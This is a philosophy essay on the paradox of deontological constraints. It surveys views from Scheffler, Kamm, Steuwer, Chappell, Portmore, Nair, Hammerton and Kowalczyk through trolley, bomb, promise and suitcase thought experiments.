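Bernard Williams wrote that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. If so, not committing murder yourself should take priority over preventing murders by others. You would be responsible for the death of the man on the bridge if you killed him, whereas responsibility for the five deaths lies with the villain.

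Ulrike Heuer holds a strong version of this view, arguing that you have reason not to violate rights but no reason to prevent other people's violations as such. The moral worth of an act depends partly on acting for the right reasons, and you cannot make the villain do that. Bruns replies that you still have strong reasons to prevent what would happen to the victims. Heuer accepts this and concludes that the puzzle lies in the ethics of killing in particular rather than in the idea of a constraint. But the five on the track are about to be killed, so killing is the case that most needs an explanation.

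A less extreme view is that you have some reason to prevent murders by others, but your reason not to commit murder yourself takes priority. This would solve the puzzle about rationality if there were a good explanation for the priority, but Scheffler doubts that there is. His reason is that you should not commit murder at least partly because murder is morally objectionable no matter who does it. Your personal aim of not committing murder therefore seems to derive from a more general objection to murder, and it is odd to put the derived aim first when doing so leads to more murders. Defending the priority requires a further reason for the personal aim, apart from how objectionable murder is in general.

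This answer is less successful at resolving the puzzle about value. Nagel asked what gives anyone the right to put the purity of their soul, or the cleanness of their hands, above the lives or welfare of many other people. Each of the five on the track has as much to lose as the man on the bridge, and it will not matter much to them whether the murderer is you or the villain.

### Killing one person to stop yourself killing five

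A further problem arises when the same person is responsible for all the killings. In a case from Frances Kamm, you have planted a bomb that will kill five people. You now regret it, but you can save them only by killing a sixth person and using the body to shield them from the blast.

Johnson (2019) argues in *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology* that philosophers have paid too little attention to what such cases imply. If the reason not to push the man off the bridge is that your own killings should concern you more than the villain's, that reason doesn't settle what to do when all of the killings are yours. If your aim is to kill as few people as possible, you should kill the sixth person, because you will then have killed one person instead of five. Heuer accepts this conclusion. Most philosophers who believe in constraints do not, because the sixth person seems to have the same right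 not to be killed as the man on the bridge, and having planted a bomb hardly gives you permission to kill someone.

Johnson rejects the view that you may violate a constraint to minimize your own violations. She argues instead that constraints are relative to times as well as to agents, so your aim is to not kill anyone now. You planted the bomb in the past, so the only person you could kill now is the sixth.

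Steuwer agrees with this verdict but thinks Johnson's explanation is weak. Suppose you poisoned five people a year ago, and the only antidote comes from the organs of someone you would have to kill. You would face the same choice if you had poisoned them yesterday, an hour ago or a moment ago, and a moment does not seem morally important, even if a year does. According to Steuwer, Johnson argues that every reason for making constraints relative to agents is also a reason for making them relative to times. Steuwer replies that you are equally responsible for every part of your life, and that the separation between two people matters morally in a way that the separation between two moments does not.

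Johnson's view has some merit, since you can only decide what to do now, and you can no longer decide not to plant the bomb. But this explains only why you have to choose now, not why killing the sixth person should matter more than the five deaths you have already set in motion. The puzzle about value is also harder here, because you cannot say that someone else is responsible for the five deaths.

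### What each victim can complain about

Steuwer tries to explain constraints by the relation between the agent and the victim. He begins with the idea that each of us is responsible for our own life. Ronald Dworkin compared us to swimmers in separate lanes, who may concentrate on their own swimming and only sometimes have to cross into another lane to help. The rule against crossing to interfere with another swimmer is stricter. If you push the man off the bridge, you take over the decision about how his life and body are used, but you don't make that decision for any of the five if you let the trolley hit them.

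This affects what each person can complain about. If you push the man off the bridge, he can complain that you killed him. If you don't, the five can complain to the villain that he killed them, but to you only that you failed to save them. Steuwer thinks their complaint against you is serious, though less serious than the man's would be, and concludes that you should not push him.

The bomb seems to refute this explanation, because you planted it, and all six people could complain that you killed them. Steuwer replies with the case of a woman who has stabbed someone. Her victim will bleed to death in half an hour, and she is wondering whether to give first aid. The stabbing is over, so if she does nothing, she is letting the victim die, just as a stranger sitting next to her would be. Similarly, you have finished planting the bomb, and your choice now is between killing the sixth person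 and letting five people die. If you let them die, you will have killed them, but you will have done so by planting the bomb.

You owe your own victims more than you owe other people. If you wrongly sprain a stranger's ankle, you have to drive them to hospital if they want you to, even if you could otherwise have left them to find their own way. Steuwer argues that such a duty does not override what you owe to third parties. For example, if you run the waiting list for kidney transplants, you may not move your partner to the top. The sixth person is also a third party, with a claim not to be killed. Steuwer adds that it would be odd to make up for breaking the constraint against killing by breaking it again.

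The five might still object that you will have killed someone either way, and that it is better to have killed one person than five. Steuwer thinks this is the wrong question, because you have to decide what to do now, and choosing by what will later be true of you is like keeping score of your own moral record. This seems a little unfair to repentant bombers, who may be thinking about the five people rather than their own record. Steuwer can reply that the duty to rescue the five, and the additional duty you have because you endangered them, already cover concern for the five.

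A more serious difficulty is that even if each of the five has a weaker complaint than the one person you would kill, there are five of them. Steuwer compares the complaints one pair at a time, on the ground that you owe duties to individuals, not groups. But anyone who thinks the numbers decide who gets the drug will ask why they don't count here too. The one person's complaint has to be so much stronger than each of the others that the five together cannot outweigh it.

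Steuwer's view explains the bomb case better than Johnson's, and it plausibly answers the objection that it gives too much weight to keeping your own hands clean. If the point of the constraint were to keep your hands clean, it would be wrong to kill even someone who wanted to die. On Steuwer's view, a person who wants to die has no complaint, so the constraint does not apply. His view also explains why you may sacrifice one great painting to shield five others from a bomb you have planted, since paintings have no complaints.

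This solves the puzzle about rationality, because pushing the man would not improve your relation to him or to the five. The puzzle about value partly remains. Steuwer has shown that the constraint protects the man on the bridge and not just your conscience, but the villain has also taken over the lives of the five people on the track. The comparison with swimming lanes makes it plausible that interfering is worse than failing to help, but it does not show that interfering is so much worse that you should let five people die.

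### Inviolability

Kamm's explanation focuses on what kind of beings the victims are. Nozick had suggested something similar. According to Essential Scholars (2022), he thought side constraints protect our capacity to shape our lives by an overall plan, which makes a meaningful life possible. This view faces the usual difficulty that the five on the track have plans too, and you would protect more people's plans by pushing the man.

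Kamm avoids this difficulty by basing constraints on a moral status she calls inviolability. You are inviolable if others may not harm you in certain ways, even to prevent more harm of the same kind. This status depends on what others may do to you, not on what they actually do. The five still have it when the villain murders them, which is part of why he acts so wrongly. But if you were permitted to push the man, there would be fewer murders and nobody would be inviolable, including the five.

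This is a good answer to the puzzle about rationality. Pushing the man cannot give anyone more of the status, so you don't fail to promote it by refusing. It also covers the bomb case without any argument about times or separate acts, because the sixth person's status does not depend on who planted the bomb.

Kamm answers the puzzle about value by saying that without constraints we would have to believe "in a less sublime and elevated conception of ourselves". That may be true, but a person tied to a railway track could reasonably prefer a less elevated status and a better chance of survival. Shelly Kagan objected that constraints also lower our status in one way. They make each of us more inviolable but less *saveable*, because they forbid others from doing certain things to save us. So it is not clear that constraints make us more important overall.

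Bruns defends a version of Kamm's view that he calls the hyperinviolability account, which gives our moral standing priority over what happens to us. He argues that Kagan's objection fails as a criticism of the view on its own terms. He claims only that it is plausible and rational to think about ethics with this priority, not to have proved that we should. If he is right, people who believe in constraints are not contradicting themselves, but he has given those who care more about what happens to people no decisive reason to change their minds.

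McNaughton and Rawling (1998), in *On Defending Deontology*, raise a different objection, which focuses on Nagel's 1995 version of the argument. Nagel argued that we would all be worse off if we had no rights, and therefore we do have rights. In general, showing that something would be better if it were true does not show that it is true. Nagel admitted that this type of argument was curious, but suggested that it might have a place in ethics, where the conclusion is moral rather than factual.

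McNaughton and Rawling object that if people are not inviolable, nothing we do can make them so, even if it would be good for them to be inviolable. They also question whether we would be worse off without rights, since nobody could violate rights that we did not have. And "inviolability" seems to be just another name for having such rights, so it can hardly explain why we have them. Nagel replied that any attempt to make a basic moral idea easier to understand will involve looking at the same thing in a different way.

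This reply is reasonable if the aim is to understand constraints. Kamm describes clearly what would be lost if you were permitted to push the man. But if the aim is to show that you are not permitted to push him, an appeal to inviolability more or less assumes the conclusion.

### Rejecting the demand to minimize

McNaughton and Rawling prefer to reject the assumption that creates the puzzle, which is that the rightness of an act depends entirely on how much good it does. They think anyone who accepts it will lose the argument to the consequentialist. Suppose you say that pushing the man is wrong because it fails to respect him. A consequentialist can agree that respect is very valuable, and then point out that disrespecting one person could stop two others from being disrespected. The consequentialist can give the same reply for any other value you propose. McNaughton and Rawling call this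 the "consequentialist vacuum cleaner" because it sucks up every value in turn.

Their alternative comes from Ross's account of promises, on which you should keep your promise even if breaking it would get other people to keep more of theirs. So at least some duties do not require you to minimize violations. McNaughton and Rawling admit that this does not prove that there are constraints, because you make promises to particular people, whereas a constraint protects strangers. They suggest that torturing someone would put you in a relation to that person that you should avoid at almost any cost, but they do not think one can derive this from anything more basic.

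Philippa Foot also rejected the assumption, for another reason. She thought that talk of better and worse states of affairs belongs to the virtue of benevolence, which is only one virtue among several, so when justice forbids an act, we cannot go on to ask whether it would lead to a better state of affairs overall. Scheffler replies that people ask this all the time, for example when they worry that violating someone's rights would do more good than respecting them. He also points out that one can state the puzzle without mentioning states of affairs, by saying only that murder is morally objectionable and that there will be fewer murders if you push the man.

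Paul Hurley and T. M. Scanlon have argued that it is not always rational to promote what one values. This seems right in many cases, since someone who values friendship does not have to betray a friend so that there will be more friendships in the world. Steuwer thinks that this defence of constraints is incomplete, because most people agree that you should save the larger number when you can do so without harming anyone. We still need to know why the number of lives saved matters then but not when you would have to violate one person's rights. Steuwer says that an answer can focus on the agent or on the victim. He also mentions a third kind of answer, Christopher McMahon's argument that we are not forced to minimize violations because there are other ways to prevent what is bad about them. McMahon admits that this still leaves minimizing them as an option.

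McNaughton and Rawling can reply that explanations have to stop somewhere. Consequentialists do not explain why morality should be concerned only with increasing the good, and seem to regard it as self-evident. It is no worse to regard the constraint against murder as basic. This is a fair reply to a consequentialist, but it is less satisfying for someone who feels drawn both ways, and who already believes that it is wrong to push the man but wants to know why the other five lives do not change this. Scheffler wrote that to such a person it may seem that "human practical reason may be at war with itself".

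Rejecting the demand to minimize therefore solves the puzzle about rationality, since there is nothing irrational about failing to minimize violations if you were never required to. But it does not say why the claim of the man on the bridge should prevail over what will happen to the five, so anyone who takes the puzzle about value seriously will still need something like Steuwer's complaints or Kamm's inviolability. (Some consequentialists try to keep the demand to do what is best by ranking outcomes differently for each agent, as Portmore, in *Consequentializing Constraints*, does.)

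Scheffler could find no convincing rationale for constraints, but he did not become an act consequentialist. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), he explores a "hybrid" view that has prerogatives but no constraints. On this view, you are always permitted to bring about the best outcome but not always required to. If killing one patient to save five had the best outcome, the surgeon would do nothing wrong by killing him. Scheffler thought prerogatives were much easier to justify than constraints, but most people find it much more plausible that killing the patient is wrong than that it is permissible.

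## What an onlooker should want when a preventive killing may fail

Scheffler's puzzle about constraints, and the answers to it, concern the person who has to decide whether to kill. Suppose instead that you are an onlooker who cannot influence what happens. Five murderers are each about to kill a different innocent person. Frank, who has nothing to do with their plans, is deciding whether to try to stop all five by killing a sixth innocent person. If he kills that person but fails to stop the murders, six people will die instead of five. What should you hope he does?

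Kieran Setiya thinks you should hope that Frank does not kill anyone. Richard Yetter Chappell (2021), in *The Cost of Constraints*, quotes Setiya's principle that, in general, if you should not harm one person to benefit others, you should not want anyone else to do it either. On this principle, you and Frank have the same aim, so the constraint against killing is agent-neutral. Philosophers usually think that constraints have to be agent-relative, but Dougherty (2013) had already suggested a suitable agent-neutral aim, namely that nobody kills to prevent more killings by others. Frank would frustrate this aim by killing, but the five murderers would not, because they aren't trying to prevent anything.

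### Room for one murder

Chappell is a consequentialist. He thinks that anyone who believes in constraints should accept Setiya's principle, and that constraints then undermine themselves. He compares four outcomes:

- *Five killings.* Frank does nothing, and the five murderers kill their victims.
- *Successful prevention.* Frank kills the sixth person, and the other five live.
- *Failed prevention.* Frank kills the sixth person to save the five, but they die anyway.
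- *Six killings.* Frank murders the sixth person for fun, and the five murderers kill their victims.

According to Chappell, a believer in constraints has to accept four claims about what you should prefer:

1. Five killings are preferable to a successful prevention. This follows from the constraint and Setiya's principle.
2. A successful prevention is much preferable to a failed one, where "much" means by more than the difference that one ordinary murder makes. Once Frank has killed the sixth person, all that remains open is whether five more people die, and there is no reason at all to want them to.
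3. A failed prevention is at least as good as six killings. The same six people die, and wanting to save lives cannot be a worse motive than wanting to have fun.
4. Five killings are not *much* preferable to six, because the difference is exactly one murder.

These claims cannot all be true. Suppose each ordinary murder counts as −1, so that five killings are worth −5 and six −6. By the third claim, a failed prevention is no worse than −6. By the first, a successful one is worse than −5. Success is therefore better than failure by less than one murder, although five people's lives depend on it. This is an awkward result for people who think killing is so serious that one may not do it even to prevent other killings.

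Setiya had noticed that his view also implies that two random murders are preferable to a successful prevention. He defended this by saying that people whom only a wrongful killing could save are already as badly off as people who are certain to die. "The damage has been done", he wrote, and Frank's killing only makes things worse. Chappell replies that if so, little is gained when the five survive. This objection seems right, since the five would have the rest of their lives ahead of them, and it is hard to see how that could count for so little.

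### Changing the ordering

The ordering would have enough room if a failed prevention could be much worse than six killings. If each of the five lives counts fully, a failed prevention has to be five murders worse than a successful one, which puts it below −10. Frank's single killing would then count for more than five ordinary murders, just because he did it to save people. The fact that Frank uses his victim as a means would not explain why his killing is so bad, because someone who murders for fun also uses his victim, and for a much worse end.

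Perhaps what you should prefer depends on what can still happen. You hope Frank won't kill the sixth person, but once he has, you hope the five survive. Both hopes seem reasonable, and they create a problem only when someone ranks them together with a murder for fun that Frank never considered. A believer in constraints could refuse to rank them together, much as defenders of limited aggregation accept that combining hospital wards can change whom you should help.

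But refusing is harder once everything is over. Suppose you hear that yesterday either the five murderers killed their victims or Frank killed one person and saved the five, and you don't know which. One believer in constraints who discussed the argument with Chappell preferred the second outcome. Chappell agreed that someone with this preference would escape the argument, because they reject the first claim.

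### Hoping that someone acts wrongly

If you prefer the second outcome, you presumably also hope beforehand that Frank will commit a murder. Chappell shows how odd this is with two onlookers in *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* (2021), both of whom believe in constraints. Ard so badly wants the five people on the trolley track to live that he shouts "Push!" before he can stop himself. When the man on the footbridge tells him to do it himself, Ard says he mustn't, because it would be wrong. He admits it would be just as wrong for the other man, but says that is no concern of his. Anders, by contrast, tackles anyone who is about to push. Chappell thinks both are mistaken, but finds Anders more principled.

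Much of Ard's absurdity comes from his shouting. You can prefer the lesser of two evils without cheering for it, and if the five die, you can be appalled at their murderers rather than at someone who refused to push. Chappell granted this to one reader. Another reader suggested that Ard might even have a duty to stop the push, because it seems wrong to let a person die so that others can benefit. Chappell replied that Ard would then wish he were too far away to help. He probably would, but people often wish they did not have the duties they have.

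The same discussion produced a harder case for Setiya's principle. Six murderers each want to kill someone for fun, and if the sixth succeeds, the other five will fail. Chappell agreed that any impartial onlooker should prefer that the sixth succeed, and called this an interesting puzzle. This is a large concession, because the sixth murderer acts as wrongly as anyone can, yet you should prefer his success because five people will live. It would be strange if you had to oppose Frank's killing, which saves just as many people, merely because he kills in order to save them. *A New Paradox of Deontology* (2020) had used a similar case against constraints, but Chappell withdrew it because a follower of Setiya would also not want a killing that prevents others by accident. If onlookers *should* want such a killing, Setiya's principle has exceptions, and Frank's may well be one of them.

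*Preferring to Act Wrongly* (Chappell 2021) discusses the bolder view that even Frank should prefer the outcome in which he kills, although he must not bring it about. Nye, Plunkett and Ku think it would be "monstrously narcissistic" to care more about following the dictates of reason than about saving more lives. Chappell replies that a constraint does not matter if nobody should want people to respect it. Dieters may be tempted by chocolate cake, but if they think eating it would be preferable, all things considered, perhaps they should give up the diet. On the bolder view, the "obligation" not to kill would be like a code of honour that everyone agrees there is no reason to care about.

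This is persuasive about Frank, who has to act on his preferences, but less so about you. On Steuwer's explanation of constraints, Frank must not kill the sixth person because that person could complain to him about it. The sixth person has no such complaint against you for hoping the five survive. So someone who accepts this explanation can fairly easily allow onlookers to hope for the wrong act. Chappell's argument is a stronger objection to Setiya, who thinks everyone should regard Frank's killing as worse than five murders.

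### What the victims have reason to care about

If constraints exist for the sake of the people they protect, we would expect those people to care about the distinctions that constraints draw. In *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, Joe Carlsmith doubts that they have much reason to. In his example, Maria is driving to hospital and will die if she gets there late. In one case she passes Wilfred, who is hurt and will die unless she stops to help. In the other, Wilfred is healthy but stuck on a narrow bridge, and she can reach the hospital only by driving over him. It seems she may save herself in the first case but not in the second. If she sees Wilfred from a distance and cannot tell which case she is in, she does not know whether she may save her own life.

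Wilfred loses the same thing either way, and Carlsmith thinks Wilfred has no strong reason to prefer one death to the other. Suppose an avalanche is going to crush him. Spending money to ensure that a bystander merely fails to prevent the avalanche, instead of causing it, would do Wilfred no favour. It would be better to give the money to his children.

Wilfred might say he cares whether Maria wrongs him, and that she wrongs him only if she drives over him. Carlsmith finds this circular, because it assumes the moral difference between killing and letting die that Wilfred's concern was supposed to explain. The difference is also unlikely to rest on Maria's interests, since she has to die to respect it. One could insist that Wilfred has a stronger claim against being killed than against being left to die, even though neither he nor Maria has any reason to care which happens. Carlsmith thinks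 this would make morality alien to the people who are supposed to follow it.

He suspects that the same objection applies to the distinction between intended and merely foreseen harm. He also suspects that it partly explains why Scheffler's puzzle is troubling, because the five potential victims have the same concerns as the one. He does not apply it to duties to family, since people have an obvious reason to care about those relationships. He also sets aside practical defences of constraints, such as the argument that we can trust each other more when everyone observes them.

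Caring about how one dies may not have to depend on a prior moral distinction. People care whether someone turned them down for a job out of contempt or because a better candidate applied, and they can mind the contempt without first deciding that it is wrong. Wilfred might also mind if Maria treats him as part of the road. But most people would put up with a good deal of contempt for many more years of life, so this concern seems too weak to explain why Maria must die. It explains even less in Frank's case, because the five murderers treat their victims with at least as much contempt as he would show the sixth.

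### Turning constraints into rankings

Setiya fits constraints into a ranking of outcomes that everyone shares, while other philosophers give each agent a separate ranking. Both are ways of consequentializing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, you start with a moral theory's verdicts and rank the outcomes of permissible acts above those of their impermissible alternatives. You then say that an act is permissible because no alternative has a higher-ranking outcome. An outcome includes the act itself, so breaking a promise can lower the outcome's rank.

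Portmore gives an example in which Abbey can prevent Bertha and Carla from each breaking a promise, but only by breaking a comparable promise of her own. Most people think Abbey should keep her promise. Portmore gets this result by having everyone give more weight to their own promises than to other people's. Suppose each person counts their own broken promise as −3 and anyone else's as −1:

| Whose ranking | Abbey breaks her promise, the other two keep theirs | Abbey keeps her promise, the other two break theirs |
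|---|---|---|
| Abbey's | −3 | −2 |
| Bertha's | −1 | −4 |
| An onlooker's | −1 | −2 |

Abbey must keep her promise, since −2 is better than −3. Bertha and the onlooker will hope that she breaks it, as Ard would. If Bertha were in Abbey's position, the same weights would require her to keep her own promise. If four other promises were at stake instead of two, keeping her promise would be worth −4 to Abbey, and she would have to break it. The extra weight therefore also sets a threshold for when she must break her promise.

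This is not act consequentialism in the usual sense, because the rankings are not impartial. Portmore still thinks it is better than treating constraints as limits on the pursuit of one's aims, as Nozick did. His main reason is that whenever we act intentionally, even just to go for a run, we are trying to make the world go a certain way, so it is natural to conclude that we should do whatever best achieves the aims we ought to have. Telling Abbey to keep her promises would be baffling if her only aim were that people break as few promises as possible, but it makes sense if she should also aim to keep her own.

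Portmore adds that we need such aims anyway. Someone who rightly breaks a trivial promise to save a life should still regret breaking it, presumably because they should want to keep their promises. Once we have these aims, we can weigh them against each other, so we don't need an elaborate side constraint with exceptions for saving a limb, preventing a million broken promises or halving someone's risk of being murdered.

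He also thinks his view works better when there is no fact about whether an act breaks a constraint. If a sniper kills a man who is carrying a gun into a school, whether this was murder depends on whether the man would have hurt anyone. If the man had free will, there may be no fact about what he would have done. A ranking can include the probability that he would have hurt someone, whereas a rule that forbids murder gives no clear answer.

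Portmore rejects Setiya's shared ranking because he thinks that, other things being equal, each of us should prefer someone else breaking a promise to breaking one ourselves. In *Setiya on consequentialism and constraints*, Cox and Hammerton (2021) also argue that Setiya's account fails to capture some features of constraints.

A theory can give the right verdicts without giving the right explanation. A Kantian could say that an act shows proper respect for humanity if and only if it maximizes pleasure, and would then agree with utilitarians about every case. James Dreier concludes that theories with the same verdicts differ no more than Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures. Schuessler (2020), in *Why deontologists should reject agent-relative value and embrace agent-relative accountability*, disagrees, noting that Ptolemy's astronomy long predicted the same observable star positions as a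 sun-centred theory but explained them less well.

Schuessler thinks that people who refuse to lie regard their own truthfulness as what they are accountable for, not as more valuable than anyone else's. If you could have stopped others from lying only by lying yourself, their lies do not count against you. He also worries that agent-relative value makes people who believe in constraints seem to care mainly about their own purity.

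Portmore can answer the worry about purity by saying that Abbey should prefer to keep her promise to Abe because of what she owes him. But then what she owes him seems able to explain directly why she must keep the promise, and it is unclear what the preference adds.

### Whether a single ranking can contain constraints

Philosophers have often assumed that no single ranking of outcomes, however strange, is compatible with constraints. Nair, in *A Fault Line in Ethical Theory*, argues that this is harder to establish than they thought. Suppose that Sally and Tim will each commit a murder unless Mary commits one. If the outcome is better when Mary refrains, it may seem that her murder must be worse than Sally's and Tim's together. By the same reasoning, if Sally were in Mary's position, Sally's murder would have to be worse than Mary's and Tim's together. A single ranking could avoid this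 apparent conflict by treating any murder that prevents other murders as especially bad, whoever commits it. This is more or less Setiya's view.

Campbell Brown found a case in which two murders are both wrong, but no single ranking of outcomes lets a consequentialist forbid both. Mary can murder someone and thereby prevent a murder by Sally, and Sally can do the same to prevent Mary's. Only two outcomes are possible, and in each, one woman commits a murder. A consequentialist has to permit Mary's murder if it is the better outcome or if the two are equally good, and has to permit Sally's if hers is better.

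Nair calls this a shallow conflict, because someone who thinks the two outcomes are equally good can still accept that it is always permissible to bring about the *best* outcome. In Brown's case there is no best outcome. This matters because the permission to do what is best is the part of consequentialism that many people find hard to give up.

To find a deeper conflict, Nair assumes that if everyone ought to prefer one outcome to another, it is better. Nair then turns to cases with the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best by their own ranking and end up with an outcome that both rank lower than another they could have had. For example, suppose that Mary and Sally can each break a promise today, and that this would enable the *other* woman to keep two promises that she would otherwise break tomorrow. They would break the following numbers of promises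 in total:

| | Sally keeps today's promise | Sally breaks today's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Mary keeps today's promise | Mary 2, Sally 2 | Mary 0, Sally 3 |
| Mary breaks today's promise | Mary 3, Sally 0 | Mary 1, Sally 1 |

Whatever Sally does, Mary could break today's promise only to prevent Sally from breaking two, so the constraint forbids Mary from breaking it. The same is true of Sally, with the roles reversed. Suppose that on some single ranking, keeping today's promise never has a worse outcome than breaking it. If both women were going to break today's promises and Mary keeps hers instead, the outcome is no worse. If Sally then keeps hers too, the outcome is again no worse. So the outcome if both keep today's promises is no worse than the outcome if both break them.

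But if both break them, each woman breaks one promise instead of two. Both women ought to prefer that, and so should an onlooker who would rather see two broken promises than four. On Nair's assumption, it is therefore better for both to break today's promises, which contradicts the earlier result. So at some point, breaking a promise must have the best outcome and still be wrong.

A follower of Setiya will deny that everyone should prefer that both women break today's promises, since each would be breaking one promise to prevent the other from breaking more. So whether constraints conflict deeply with a single ranking depends on what onlookers should want.

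### When every option breaks the constraint

So far, the agent could always respect the constraint by doing nothing. Hammerton (2020), in *Deontic Constraints are Maximizing Rules*, discusses cases where this is impossible. Sylvia has made equally important promises to Asha, Beth and César. In one case, all three are due now, and she can keep either César's or the other two. In another, César's is due now and the other two are due next week, but if she keeps César's, she will have to break the other two.

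Hammerton distinguishes four rules that would all forbid Sylvia to break a promise just to prevent other people from breaking more of theirs. They give different answers when her own promises conflict:

| Rule | All three due now | César's due now, the others next week |
|---|---|---|
| Do not break promises | Every option is wrong | Every option is wrong |
| Do not break promises if you are able to keep them all | No verdict | No verdict |
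| Break as few promises as you can over time | Break César's | Break César's |
| At each moment, break as few promises as you can at that moment | Break César's | Keep César's |

Hammerton rejects the first two rules because they give Sylvia no guidance. Morality may sometimes give no guidance between equally bad options, as when a camp guard forces a mother to choose which of her twins will die. But it is clearly worse for Sylvia to break two promises than one. She could also break all three, and neither rule implies that this would be any worse.

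One could add a rule that Sylvia should break as few promises as possible when she cannot keep them all. Hammerton replies that this rule would give the right answers by itself, so it might as well be the constraint. Sylvia could also toss a coin between César and the other two, as Taurek might, but Hammerton thinks this conflicts with common sense as much as Taurek's view of rescues does.

Johnson accepts the first rule and the idea that every option is wrong. She thinks Sylvia should nevertheless break only one promise, because the balance of moral reasons favours it, and should feel guilty towards César. Hammerton objects that this separates what is wrong from what one ought not to do. He thinks Sylvia's mistake lies in the past, perhaps when she made promises she could not all keep. If she confesses to César beforehand and he forgives her, she has no further reason for guilt when she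 breaks the promise.

Hammerton thinks that if constraints are rules to minimize one's own violations, they fit best with agent-relative consequentialism, because it is natural to explain a duty to minimize something by how bad that thing is. But Sylvia's first case does not show that constraints are such rules. She should break one promise rather than two, just as a driver whose brakes have failed should steer into one person rather than five. Someone who gives the drug to the larger group can explain both verdicts by saying that the choice should depend on the numbers when every option breaks the constraint, even if the constraint itself is not about numbers.

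Sylvia's second case also makes it hard to choose between the two minimizing rules. A rule to break as few promises as possible over time would require her to break César's now, which sounds right. But the same rule for killing would require you to kill the sixth person in Kamm's bomb case, which most believers in constraints think would be wrong. A rule to minimize your killings at each moment forbids that killing, but the corresponding rule for promises would require Sylvia to keep César's now and break two next week.

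Neither rule gives the expected answer for both promises and killings, so perhaps people should minimize their own broken promises over time but not their own killings. Sylvia can at least try to make it up to César, but nobody can make it up to the sixth person.

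## Pushing one of three people when suitcases hide who is who

*People in Suitcases* (Kowalczyk 2022) describes a version of the footbridge case in which, unlike in the original, nobody can see who will die if you push. Three people, A, B and C, are inside closed suitcases. One suitcase is on the bridge, and the other two are on the track, in the path of a runaway trolley. Someone has just shuffled the suitcases, so nobody knows who is where, not even the people inside. If you push a lever, the suitcase on the bridge will fall and stop the trolley, killing the person inside and saving the other two.

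Each person has a 2/3 chance of dying if you do nothing and a 1/3 chance if you push, so A, B and C all have reason to want you to push. Kowalczyk calls the principle behind this Ex-Ante Pareto: you should choose the option with the best prospect for everyone, if there is one. ("Ex ante" means before anyone knows the result.) But pushing also means killing an innocent person and using their body to save others, which the constraint forbids.

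The case also removes one of the main reasons to believe in the constraint. Nozick objected to sacrificing one person for others because the victim gets nothing that outweighs the loss. Here each person gets a better chance of survival in exchange for the risk of being the one who falls.

You could deny that everyone gains by arguing that it is worse to die because someone used you than to die by accident. Thomson thought it worse to be grabbed off the street and killed for your organs than to die of organ failure after a long illness. Kowalczyk doubts that the difference is large. The gain would disappear only if falling from the bridge were twice as bad as dying under the trolley.

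*The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* (Bentham's Bulldog 2026) brought the paper to a wider audience, and one reader replied with another objection, that the person on the bridge gains nothing, since they will certainly die if you push and certainly live if you don't. So whether everyone gains seems to depend on whether you pick people out by name or by position. According to Kowalczyk, Mahtani has used a similar puzzle to argue that "everyone's prospect is better if you push" makes no sense as it stands. Kowalczyk replies that one can state the principle in terms of objective chances instead of what people happen to know. If a random device placed the suitcases only after you had decided, no one would be on the bridge yet to object.

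### Five views about the lever

Deontology usually means a moral theory that includes constraints. Under *ex ante deontology*, the constraint does not apply when breaking it gives everyone a better prospect, so you should push when the suitcases are closed but not when everyone knows who is where. Under *ex post deontology*, you should not push in either case, because you will kill someone, whatever their chances were beforehand. Kowalczyk calls the view that there are no constraints *permissivism*, which can still include prerogatives.

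Two other philosophers hold views in between. In *Should We Wish Well to All?*, Hare (2016) argues that you should do what is best in expectation for everybody, so you should push when the suitcases are closed. When you know who is where, he thinks your reasons for and against pushing are too different in kind to compare, and you may do either. In *Ignorance, Beneficence, and Rights*, Setiya (2020) argues that it can be rational to respond more strongly to the particular facts that give you reasons than to the knowledge that such facts exist. On his view, you may push a closed suitcase but not someone you can identify.

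| View | Suitcases closed | Everyone knows who is where |
|---|---|---|
| Permissivism | should push | should push |
| Ex ante deontology | should push | must not push |
| Ex post deontology | must not push | must not push |
| Hare | should push | may do either |
| Setiya | may do either | must not push |

Setiya objects to Hare that it would make no difference if the three people were perfect duplicates, or strangers you knew nothing about. Setiya also appeals to the difficulty of weighing people's survival against their autonomy. Kowalczyk objects, in a similar way, that the right answer would surely be the same if the suitcases contained children too young to have any autonomy.

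### Finding out halfway through

Kowalczyk's argument against ex ante deontology starts with a case in which the lever that topples the suitcase is rusty. You have to start pushing it at 12:00 and keep pushing until the trolley arrives at 13:15. By 13:00, everyone will have peeked out of their suitcases. If you stop then, the person on the bridge will see you, realize how close they came to death, and be mildly traumatized.

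At 12:00, pushing is in everyone's interest, so you start. At 13:00, you see that the person on the bridge is, say, A. Pushing is no longer in A's interest, so the constraint applies again and you stop. The two people on the track die, just as they would have if you had walked away at 12:00, but A is also traumatized. This violates a principle that Kowalczyk calls Sequential Pareto, which forbids following a plan that is certain to turn out the same as another available plan except that someone is worse off. Hare's and Setiya's views also allow you to start and then stop, though neither requires it.

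The obvious solution is to think ahead and not start at noon if you know that you will stop at 13:00. Decision theorists call this *sophisticated choice*, and it works for the rusty lever. Kowalczyk then changes the case so that the lever is oiled and you can topple the suitcase instantly, at either 12:00 or 13:00. If you topple it at 12:00, the two survivors will have to listen to an extra hour of agonized screaming, which will mildly traumatize them.

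You know that if you wait, you will see who is on the bridge and refuse to push, which leaves each person with a 2/3 chance of death. You push now because that reduces the chance to 1/3, though it causes the survivors some trauma. But if you had waited and pushed at 13:00, the same person would have died and the other two would have been spared the screaming. You could say that you never had this option, because you knew your conscience would stop you. Kowalczyk answers that nothing outside you prevents you from waiting and then pushing.

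Thinking ahead also gives you a reason to avoid finding out who is in which suitcase. People sometimes have good reasons to avoid information, as when a teacher covers the names on exam papers because knowing them could bias the marks. But an ex ante deontologist thinks that knowing who is on the bridge would lead you to the *right* decision at 13:00, so it is odd to act early to avoid making it. Bentham's Bulldog imagines running up to an ordinary footbridge with your eyes closed so you do not know whom you are pushing.

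Bentham's Bulldog also borrows Hare's red ear sticking out of a crack in the suitcase, and doubts that you could ever know enough about the person to make pushing wrong. Ex ante deontology implies that you can. Suppose seeing the ear raises the probability that A is on the bridge to *p*. Then A's risk of death is *p* if you push and 1 − *p* if you don't, so pushing stops being in A's interest when *p* reaches one half. A slightly better view of an ear could then turn a duty to push into a duty not to, which is still strange.

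The other repair, *resolute choice*, is to stick to the plan. On this approach, you may push at 13:00 even though you can see A, because at noon it was in everyone's interest that you wait and then push. Thomson defended a similar view in 1990. She thought you could kill one person to save others if it had once been to everyone's advantage that you would do so, and nothing had changed except that it was now clear who the one would be.

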